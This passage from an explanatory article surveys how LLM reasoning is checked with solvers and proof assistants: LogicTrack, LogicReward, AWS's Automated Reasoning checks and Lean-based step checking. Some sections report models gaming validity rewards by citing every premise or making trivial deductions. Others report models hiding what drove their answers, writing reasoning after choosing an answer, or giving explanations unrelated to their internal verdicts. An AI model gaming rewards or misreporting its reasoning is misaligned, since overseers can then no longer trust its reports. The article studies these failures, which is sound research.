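| LogiQA | 61.9% → 54.6% | 82% | 86% |

On ProofWriter's artificial puzzles, a high share of verified steps suggests that the answer is right, as a pass from VeriCoT did. On SARA and FOLIO, this share is hardly informative, and on LogiQA, wrong answers had slightly more verified steps than right ones.

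One possible reason is that a solver accepts any step that follows, even if it isn't useful. If LogicTrack rejects an inference that doesn't follow, the model can pass the check by repeating a premise or drawing an irrelevant consequence, without getting any closer to the answer. Reading-comprehension questions may make this worse. An argument that one option fits a passage better than the others can be good without being deductively valid, and rejecting it may remove the reasoning that would have led to the right choice.

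Translation errors could have the same effect, because when GPT-4o-mini fails to put a sound step into formulas, the model has to rewrite it. In this test, GPT-4o-mini also did the reasoning, so it could misread a passage and then repeat the mistake as translator and judge. Finally, the score covers the steps but not the choice of answer. Hu and colleagues don't break down the LogiQA errors, so their results don't show which of these problems mattered most.

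An experiment on SARA also suggests that most of the gain in accuracy does not come from the solver. When Hu and colleagues used only the fidelity score, which relies mainly on the model judge, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the full system. Its share of unverified steps rose from 32.55% to 37.19%. Llama did slightly better with fidelity alone (63.97%) than with the full score (63.60%). The researchers report no version that rewrites steps at random, which would show how much a model gains from just having another try.

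### Training a model to backtrack

Running a translator and a solver at every step is slow, so Hu and colleagues also tried to teach models to correct themselves. They collected about 6,000 traces from LogicTrack's searches, keeping only those with a correct answer and a fully verified final path. Many of these traces still contain a rejected step, followed by a special backtrack token and the corrected step. They then fine-tuned three models on the traces, and the trained models work without a solver.

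In one example, Alex is a "tumpus", and a chain of rules implies that every tumpus is a "yumpus". Yumpuses are not cold, and the question is whether Alex is cold. The fine-tuned model first wrote that Alex cannot be cold because "zumpuses" are dull, which does not follow. It then produced the backtrack token, continued along the chain to "yumpus" and got the right answer.

| | Accuracy: original model | Accuracy: with LogicTrack | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Unverified steps: original model | Unverified steps: with LogicTrack | Unverified steps: fine-tuned |
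|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 68.1% | 41.7% | 18.7% | 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 63.1% | 37.9% | 24.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 47.4% | 30.7% | 46.7% |

The last column is an average over all questions, calculated from the paper's results for each benchmark. The fine-tuned models were the most accurate, but their steps were no easier to verify than before training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models "internalize" the checking of steps, citing a rise in the weighted accuracy score. But that score also rises when a model just gets more answers right, as happened here.

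Much of the gain may come from training on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. On SARA, the only benchmark that contributed nothing to the training data, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 52.9% to 63.2% and Qwen's from 62.5% to 63.6%, but lowered Mistral's from 59.9% to 51.8%. The backtracking itself does seem to help. When the researchers left the rejected steps out of Qwen's training data, its share of unverified steps was higher on every benchmark.

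### Scoring finished chains for training

Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LogicReward*, had already used a proof assistant to choose training data. They collected eight answers to each of about 6,000 questions and scored the finished chains. The score combines whether the final answer is right, whether each step's premises come from the problem, and whether Isabelle can prove the step. They fine-tuned models on the best answer to each question, and then trained them to prefer the best answer to the worst. (Feng and colleagues used a similar recipe with VeriCoT.)

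After this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.4% over eight benchmarks. With the same procedure, it averaged 66.0% when a learned reward model scored the steps and 60.2% when GPT-4o picked the best and worst answers. LogicReward's advantage shrank when Xu and colleagues removed the answer key from the scoring. It then reached 64.3%, one point more than a score based only on the probability the model assigned to its own words.

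That margin may be narrow partly because the proof check often could not run. Even after a model added unstated assumptions to the steps, only 39.5% of the translations had valid syntax. Further rewriting raised this to 72.6%. For the rest, LogicReward falls back on the same word probabilities. Training also lowered the LogiQA accuracy of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 67.9% to 63.2%.

Hu and colleagues compared the two systems and report 43.4% accuracy for LogicReward's released Llama model, below the untrained Llama's 55.1%. LogicReward's model scored 1.55% on e-SNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. A score that low suggests that the model's answers didn't fit the test's format, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

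Other researchers use the solver during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives a correct answer a reward of 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 if any fail. To discourage trivial deductions, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards only steps that are valid and not already implied by earlier ones. On logic-grid puzzles, this raised accuracy by up to 15.43 points over the strongest method that rewarded only final answers.

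Another weakness of rewarding valid steps is that a model can cite every premise it has without losing reward, because in classical logic adding a premise never makes a valid step invalid. In one of LogicTrack's printed traces, the model copies all 18 of the puzzle's premises into a step that needs five.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model trains against such a reward. The model had to explain the decisions of access-control rules that were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which facts each decision depended on. When the reward measured only whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision, it rose to 0.940, while the true score, which also penalizes irrelevant facts, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight facts when the decision depended on only three. Training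 on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average. These results come from a four-billion-parameter model and one narrow task, but an entailment test also fails to penalize irrelevant facts.

### Whether the model used the reasoning it wrote

If the written argument is sound, its conclusion is right, even if the model reached it in some other way. That is enough for Dana, who only wants to know about her kettle. The shop's manager also has to decide whether the chatbot can handle returns unsupervised, and that depends on how it arrives at its answers. A chatbot that promises everyone a refund and then looks for a rule to support the promise would produce a sound argument for Dana, but it would also promise a refund to someone who tried to return something after 40 days.

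Models sometimes write arguments that leave out what decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favors option B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

How much the text reveals about a model's answer seems to depend on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. It compared them with another language model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level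 science questions, the probes and the text-only model improved at about the same rate. The contrast was weaker for a second model, GPT-OSS. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

On easy questions, then, a logical check may examine an argument that the model wrote after settling on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso likewise found in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

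Boppana and colleagues also found signs of real deliberation. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in answers where the probes showed large changes of belief. It's unclear whether this would hold for a model that has learned backtracking from LogicTrack's edited traces. In one printed example, the fine-tuned model produces the backtrack token after deriving that Sally is not opaque, a step that was irrelevant to the question but valid.

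Du and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps by having small Qwen3 models continue their reasoning 50 times from each point and counting how often they reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, while the second led it to find a sign error and raised the chance of its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Most steps changed little, but the reasoning could still have mattered, because the model kept reasoning in each continuation and could make the same point in other words. Model judges that read the text were poor at picking out the steps that mattered, and even a specially trained one did badly when the final answer was right. A solver has less information than these judges because it receives only a translation of the text.

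Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not reliably make its answers depend more on its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. To measure how much the model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the answer changed. This reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, which became harder on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

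A model trained on a verifier's verdicts can also write explanations unrelated to those verdicts. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained very small models so that a verifier program's verdict could be read from their internal states while they wrote an explanation. In a test with computer code, the verdict could be read 98.6% of the time, and the models' formal claims about the code were correct, but their explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms.

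Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model rely more on its reasoning and to make that reasoning easier to follow. One was to fine-tune the model on a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The other was to add either of their measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy. LogicTrack's score includes no measure of this kind.

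## How Amazon checks chatbot answers against a written policy

VeriCoT and LogicTrack both let a language model supply unstated premises during the check, and some of those premises are wrong. A company with written rules can instead fix its axioms in advance. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks, which its researchers shorten to ARc. It became generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, the AWS platform for running AI models. ARc tests whether the chatbot's final answer, rather than its chain of thought, follows from the company's policy and the facts in the customer's question.

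### From a policy document to variables and rules

ARc translates the policy into logic before any customer asks a question. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the procedure. ARc first divides the document into passages. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes them as variables and rules in SMT-LIB. If a rule has faulty syntax, the model gets the error and tries again. ARc then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing, and combines all the rules into one policy model. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

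The refund rule at Dana's shop might look like this:

```
(=> (and (<= daysSincePurchase 30) hasReceipt) refundDue)
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y". The first section's version of this rule began with "for every item x", but ARc uses no such quantifiers, and its variables describe a single case, here Dana's. An and colleagues consider this sufficient because policies written for people to read rarely need complicated quantifiers.

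Each variable has a description in ordinary language. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating answers accurately. In one of its examples, the variable `tenureMonths` is described as "How long the employee has worked". A model that reads only this may not convert "2 years" into 24. A better description states the unit and includes an instruction to convert years to months.

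People can read the rules in SMT-LIB or as English sentences. The English comes from fixed templates because a language model might misstate a rule. Links that AWS added in early 2026 let reviewers compare the rules and variables with the wording of the source document (AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026)).

Users can also test the rules by writing a question, an answer and the finding they expect, or by having the solver generate scenarios that the rules allow. The shop's owner might see a scenario in which a customer gets a refund for a kettle returned after 40 days. The rule above allows this because it doesn't cover late returns. If the owner doesn't give late refunds, the policy needs another rule.

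### Three translations of every answer

When the chatbot answers a customer, ARc sends the question and the answer to three language models. Each model separately translates them into premises P, which usually come from the question, and a conclusion C, which usually comes from the answer. For Dana, P would be that daysSincePurchase is 12 and hasReceipt is true, and C would be refundDue. An answer with several claims produces several pairs of P and C.

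A solver then compares the translations and gives each pair a confidence score:

confidence = (translations that entail "if P, then C" and do not rule out P) / (all translations)

The second condition excludes vacuous support from translations that contradict the premises. By default, all three translations must support a pair before ARc tests it against the policy.

Suppose the chatbot tells Dana that she will get a refund on her card, and the policy has a variable for the method of payment. Two models translate only the refund, and the third also translates the payment to her card. All three translations entail the refund, so the refund scores 3/3. Only one entails payment to the card, so that claim scores 1/3 and ARc reports it as ambiguous.

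Models can agree on a translation because they all misunderstood the text in the same way. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a single model translate each text ten times and grouped the translations that were logically equivalent. When one group was much larger than the others, it was likely to contain the correct translation. When the groups were closer in size, the correct translation could be in the second largest. When the translations disagreed widely, a group's size was a poor indicator of whether it was correct.

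Repeating a translation with the same model doesn't always correct an error. Qwen3-14B, one of the models that Hou and colleagues tested, translated 42.7% of the FOLIO texts correctly on the first attempt. With ten attempts the figure was still 42.7%, so whenever the first translation was wrong, the other nine were wrong too. ARc uses several models, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

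Disagreement between translations can also reveal a problem in the source text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used repeated translation to find ambiguities in the requirements for medical-device software.

### The seven findings

ARc gives each claim one of seven findings:

| Finding | When ARc gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim | Dana returned the kettle after 12 days with a receipt, so she gets a refund |
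| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the claim's negation | The facts are the same, but the chatbot refuses a refund |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with the rules and premises, which do not entail it | The chatbot promises a refund because 12 days have passed, and nobody has mentioned a receipt |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another | Dana returned the kettle after −3 days, and a rule excludes negative numbers |
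| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The chatbot writes "it qualifies", and "it" could be either of two items |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the content | The chatbot states when the shop opens |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | The answer contains hundreds of linked claims |

The first four findings match the four outcomes of the two solver queries in the first section. ARc tests for "impossible" before "valid", so an answer cannot be marked valid merely because its premises are contradictory.

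For a satisfiable claim, ARc also returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Dana has no receipt in any scenario where she gets no refund, so the second scenario shows the chatbot which condition its answer left out. If an answer contains several claims, ARc gives the whole answer the worst of their findings, and it ranks ambiguity as the worst.

ARc sends its findings to the company's own software, which controls what happens next, and doesn't block anything itself. AWS recommends showing valid answers and withholding invalid ones. For satisfiable answers, it suggests adding the missing conditions, asking the customer about them, or showing the answer with a caveat.

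### A park ticket on a budget of $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, and 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits. A credit is worth $1, and five cost $3.
- Using credits limits the discount to 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

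A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. Whether it is right depends on the credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost to the visitor before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
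| Cost with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The senior can get in with six cents to spare by buying 15 credits. ARc therefore labels the chatbot's answer "satisfiable", because it is true only if the senior buys no credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the answer valid. They correctly calculated the price without credits, then dismissed credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating what the visit would cost with them.

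The solver's result also depends on ARc's interpretation of "final expense" in the tax rule as what the visitor actually spends, which only the park can confirm. If the park meant the admission fee, the tax would be 10% of $38.125, and the visit with credits would cost $35.94. The policy model allows no more than 15 credits for this fee, so the chatbot's "no" would be correct.

### What "99%" measures

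AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that the service delivers "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, report 42.4% accuracy. Their result above 99% is for a different measure, which they call soundness.

The researchers based their test on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers are correct only under stated conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed conclusions and merged contradictory answers. The test had 563 answers, of which 377 were correct. ARc extracted the rules without human correction and checked every answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The researchers counted every finding other than "valid" as a rejection.

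ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. This gives three quite different figures:

- soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- precision = correct approvals / all approvals = 169/179 = 94.4%
- recall = correct approvals / all decisions about correct answers = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

In logic, a sound system never proves anything that does not follow. Soundness here is a rate, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. Precision, the share of approvals that are correct, is more useful to someone reading an approved answer, and about one approval in 18 was wrong.

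The table compares ARc with other methods on the same test. The last row and the share of approvals that were wrong are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
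| ARc, single translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Model judge, three verdicts must agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| Model judge with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers from a model | 1,094 | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 0% | 33.0% |

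Much of ARc's lead in soundness over the model judges comes from approving fewer answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three agreeing judges. That difference could be due to chance, especially since ARc's ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers. If ARc had approved 396 answers at the same error rate, about 22 would have been wrong and its soundness would have been 98.7%, below the researchers' target of 99%.

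Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals compared with using a single translation, but it also removed 148 correct ones. LINC was the only other method to reach the target. It made one wrong approval, but it failed to put the question and answer into formulas in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

The launch announcement cites no test to support its figure, and AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't explain the figure either. Taken literally, "detecting correct responses" describes recall, which was 14.9% in this test. A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, more carefully limits the claim to "unambiguous translations". But all 179 approvals in this test were based on three translations that agreed, and 94.4% of those approvals were right.

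### Why Amazon accepts low recall

An and colleagues reply that ARc is meant for regulated industries, where a wrong answer, such as telling customers they qualify for an interest-free loan when they don't, does real harm. When ARc rejects a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. In their view, low recall therefore leads to more deferrals but not more failures.

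Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a wrong approval costs compared with a review. If staff had reviewed every answer the checker didn't approve in the test, they would have had 1,510 reviews with ARc and 1,018 with the model judge using extended thinking. The judge would have saved 492 reviews but let through 39 more wrong answers, or about one for every 13 reviews saved. On these figures, ARc is the better choice if a wrong approval costs more than about 13 reviews. A false promise about a mortgage easily costs more than that, though a mistaken refund for a kettle may not.

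A third of the answers in this test were wrong, and a company would be unlikely to use a chatbot with that error rate. If 95% of the chatbot's answers were right and the checkers performed as they did in the test, the break-even point would rise to about 110 reviews, because there would be far fewer wrong answers to catch. An and colleagues also warn that their altered answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes.

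Revising answers reduces deferrals. The researchers took customer policies from six businesses, corrected the extracted rules by hand, and had a model revise each rejected answer using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. On the ConditionalQA answers, where nobody had corrected the rules, the share rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

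Revision resolves some findings more often than others. Within five rounds, 83.3% of invalid answers and 68.8% of satisfiable ones became valid, but only 24.6% of ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones did. The feedback on a satisfiable answer often shows which condition to add, while rewording an answer cannot fix two rules that contradict each other.

These figures come from using ARc to check revisions guided by its own feedback. An and colleagues therefore also assessed the revised ConditionalQA answers using the agreed verdicts of three model judges. Against those verdicts, ARc's soundness was 89.9%, which implies that the judges rejected about 43% of the revised answers ARc had approved. The judges aren't a reliable standard, since they had rejected two thirds of the correct answers in the main test, but their disagreement with ARc leaves it unclear how many of the new approvals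 were right.

Model judges performed worse when they guided the revisions themselves. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved 42.0% of answers before revision and 94.6% after one round. The test included 14 questions that the source documents do not answer, so no reply to them should have passed. After up to ten rounds, the single judge had approved a reply to each of the 14, and three agreeing judges had approved replies to nine. ARc was less prone to this error under repeated revision and approved a reply to only one. It approved fewer answers overall, but at its general rate of 23.6%, it would have approved about three of the 14.

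### When the extracted rules are wrong

Setting the axioms in advance helps only if they match the policy. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* lists errors to look for in the extracted rules. Two variables, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, may mean the same thing, so different translators may use different ones. Rules may also be missing or conflict with each other.

A "bare assertion" is a rule without an "if". For example, the model might extract the statement that the employee is eligible for parental leave but leave out the conditions. AWS warns that bare assertions can lead to unexpected "impossible" findings. This one would also make ARc approve every answer that the employee is eligible, even if they started work yesterday, because their eligibility would be an axiom.

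An and colleagues studied such errors in Ryanair's refund policy. The document states near the beginning that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It lists exceptions much later, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. ARc extracted these as two separate rules:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
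```

The two rules conflict when a passenger is denied boarding on a flight that operated, because the first rule bars a refund and the second grants one. When the chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, ARc reported "impossible" and displayed both rules. Adding the exceptions to the first rule fixes the conflict, because the rule then no longer covers these passengers.

Other problems came from the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Someone who knows what the airline intended has to decide these points.

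Correcting the rules took several hours of work. The researchers then compared the original and corrected versions on 62 test items:

| | Extracted rules | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 13 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

After people corrected the rules, recall nearly doubled and both wrong approvals disappeared, but ARc still rejected more than half of the correct answers. They had used some of the test items while doing so and held back only about a third, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the test. Twenty approvals are also too few to show that wrong ones have become rare.

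ARc caught the Ryanair error because the two rules conflicted, but a missing rule produces no conflict. In an AWS example, a chatbot wrongly tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that she qualifies for parental leave. The only relevant rule grants leave after six months, and no rule excludes part-time staff. The translation is accurate, so ARc reports "valid", and someone has to know the right answer to notice the error.

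AWS suggests asking for a rule that makes part-time employees ineligible for leave. Adding that rule alone would recreate the Ryanair problem, because the old rule would still make them eligible. The old rule also has to be limited to full-time employees.

Since June 2026, ARc has been able to propose such repairs itself (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). It tries changes to the rules until the user's tests pass, and a person then accepts or discards the result. A bad rule can still pass if no test covers it, so AWS recommends a second report that scores how accurately the rules represent the source document, and treats a lower score as a reason to reject the change.

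### What a valid finding leaves out

A "valid" finding covers only the parts of an answer that ARc could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, ARc may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, which AWS advises treating as a warning, but software that checks only for "valid" would miss it.

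ARc also doesn't detect off-topic answers or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the input. It supports only US English and needs the complete answer, so a chatbot cannot display its reply word by word while ARc checks it. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues.

Much of that time goes into translation. Hou and colleagues measured a median translation time of 16.7 seconds for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.0 seconds for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the small model on Claude's translations, selected mainly by how well repeated attempts agreed. Training raised the share of FOLIO texts that the small model translated correctly on the first attempt from 15.6% to 44.1%.

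AWS has since extended the approach to AI agents' actions. In December 2026 it previewed Greenlight, which checks what agents are about to do and blocks actions that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

### A solver or a model judge

The argument for using a solver is that it can certify each answer separately. With a judge that is right 99.9% of the time, a customer still can't know whether a particular answer is one of the exceptions, as Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Position*. They recommend solvers for problems such as compliance checking, where the rules are strict and people can state them exactly, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and breaking a rule has serious consequences.

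Their main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network that learned to solve the puzzles, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles that mostly had fewer digits filled in. NeurASP, which uses a neural network to read the digits and a solver to fill in the grid, satisfied the rules every time.

But if the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the solver will correctly solve the wrong puzzle. Refund policies are harder to read than digits, and some policies have no exact rules to extract. AWS gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence that translates badly. So for company policies, the first of the three conditions is the doubtful one.

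AWS's *Prove it part 2* promotes the solver with the claim that it "never asserts something it cannot prove". This is true of the formulas, but each of the ten wrong approvals in the test also came with a proof. The proof records the rules and facts behind the verdict, so an auditor can read it and find the faulty rule, as the researchers did with Ryanair's. A model judge can also explain its verdict, but the explanation is not guaranteed to support it. In the park example, both models gave confident reasons for a wrong verdict.

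The judge has the advantage of reading the whole text, so the word "fake" can affect its verdict even if nobody created a variable for it. It also needs no policy model that someone has to correct and maintain. It approves far more correct answers than ARc, and its share of wrong approvals was only slightly higher in the main test. The judges in that test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Better models should improve both judges and translators, so it's unclear which approach will gain more.

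In a slightly smaller test, An and colleagues also gave three agreeing model judges the rules that ARc had extracted instead of the original document. Soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. Of the judges' 277 approvals, 6.5% were wrong, close to ARc's 5.6% in the main test, even though the judges used no solver. Some of ARc's caution may therefore come from writing the policy out as explicit rules, whether a solver or a language model applies them.

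## How mathematical steps are checked in a proof assistant

ARc checks answers against rules that a company wrote and that people may need hours to correct, but in mathematics most of the axioms are already settled. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems, and Lean's kernel has checked the proof of every theorem.

The library rests on three standard axioms. They state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and that related objects can count as the same object, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. A strict checker allows no other axioms. For example, the agent in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) may not declare its own.

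A model therefore cannot make a bad step pass by inventing a rule, as VeriCoT's premise generator can. But the translator still chooses the hypotheses of each statement. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. A model concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean proves that the original price is 36. Mathlib defines multiplication, but the 0.4 is the translator's reading of "60% off". If the translator had written 0.6, Lean would have accepted an original price of $24 instead.

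### One inequality and three outcomes

Suppose a model is solving 3 − 2x < 7. It subtracts 3 from both sides, divides by −2 and gets x > −2. Safe's method uses the inequality before the change as the hypothesis and the one after it as the claim:

```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : 3 - 2 * x < 7) : x > -2 := by
  linarith
```

The first line declares a real number x and a hypothesis h, and the claim follows the last colon. The command `linarith` finds a proof with an automated routine for linear inequalities. The proof shows that x > −2 whenever 3 − 2x < 7. It doesn't show the converse, which is also needed if the model's answer is that the solutions are exactly the numbers greater than −2.

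Now suppose the model forgets to reverse the inequality sign and writes x < −2. No proof of this step exists, but a prover's failure to find one doesn't establish that. To refute the step, the checker has to prove its negation:

```
theorem step_fails : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 3 - 2 * x < 7 → x < -2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0 (by norm_num)
  linarith
```

The proof uses x = 0 as a counterexample. This value satisfies the first inequality, because 3 < 7, but 0 is not less than −2. If the translation is faithful, the step is wrong.

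To refute a step, a checker must negate the whole statement, including "for all x". For example, the step from x > −2 to x > 0 is invalid because x = −1 is a counterexample. A checker that kept the hypothesis and negated only the conclusion would have to prove that x > −2 implies x ≤ 0 for all x, which is also false, so it would miss the error.

The third outcome is that the prover runs out of time or attempts. This might mean that the step is wrong. But Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* that it might also mean the statement mixes incompatible types of object, the library lacks a fact, or the search was too short.

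Sound mathematical steps often fail the check. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), models wrote proofs that paired each sentence with a piece of Lean code, without seeing Lean's output. Another model classified the first failure in each proof, and Claude Opus 5 then reviewed samples of 30 failed steps without seeing the classifications. In the four classes of failure that came from the Lean code, it judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps to be sound. These classes made up more than a third of all failures. Even in the two largest classes of errors classified as mathematical, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound. The reviewer can also make mistakes, but given these figures, a failed proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong.

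### Why sound steps fail to translate

Writers leave out whatever they expect the reader to remember. A proof may state at the start that x is positive and, a page later, go from x² > 9 to x > 3. If the translator omits the assumption that x is positive, the formal step is false, because x = −4 is a counterexample. Lean can then refute the step even though it was sound in the original proof.

The phrase "without loss of generality" leaves out an argument. Someone proving a fact about two numbers a and b may write "without loss of generality, a ≤ b", meaning that the other case is the same with the names exchanged. In Lean, the proof must also show that the general claim follows from this special case. A translator that just adds a ≤ b as a hypothesis skips this step, so Lean checks a weaker claim. This can hide an error, such as assuming a ≥ b ≥ c in a proof about a²b + b²c + c²a. That expression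 keeps its value when a, b and c rotate, so one may assume that a is the largest, but not that b ≥ c as well.

Geometry problems are difficult to translate into Lean because some of their facts may appear only in a diagram, such as that a point lies inside a triangle or that two lines meet on a particular side of a circle. The translator has to state each such fact as a hypothesis. Only 873 of the 30,809 step statements that Liu and colleagues collected were about geometry. Their prover proved 72% of these, compared with 82% of the number theory statements. Counting problems are also difficult to translate, because the translator has to decide how to represent the things to be counted.

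Lean's definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. Every operation in Lean has to return a value, so the library assigns one where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) lists two such conventions, 1/0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that n − 1 < n for every natural number n is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. Lean can also prove that 1/x ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0, including x = 0, where 1/x is ordinarily undefined. The translator can avoid the first problem by using integers and the second by requiring x to be positive.

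### Safe: choosing among finished solutions

Safe takes several finished solutions to a problem and picks the one most likely to be right. A language model splits each solution into steps, and GPT-4o writes Lean statements for them. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts at each statement. Every step ends in one of four states:

- It needs no check, for instance because it only repeats something.
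- GPT-4o failed to formalize it.
- The prover proved it.
- The prover failed to prove it.

Safe never tries to disprove a step, so the last state includes both false steps and true steps that the prover could not prove.

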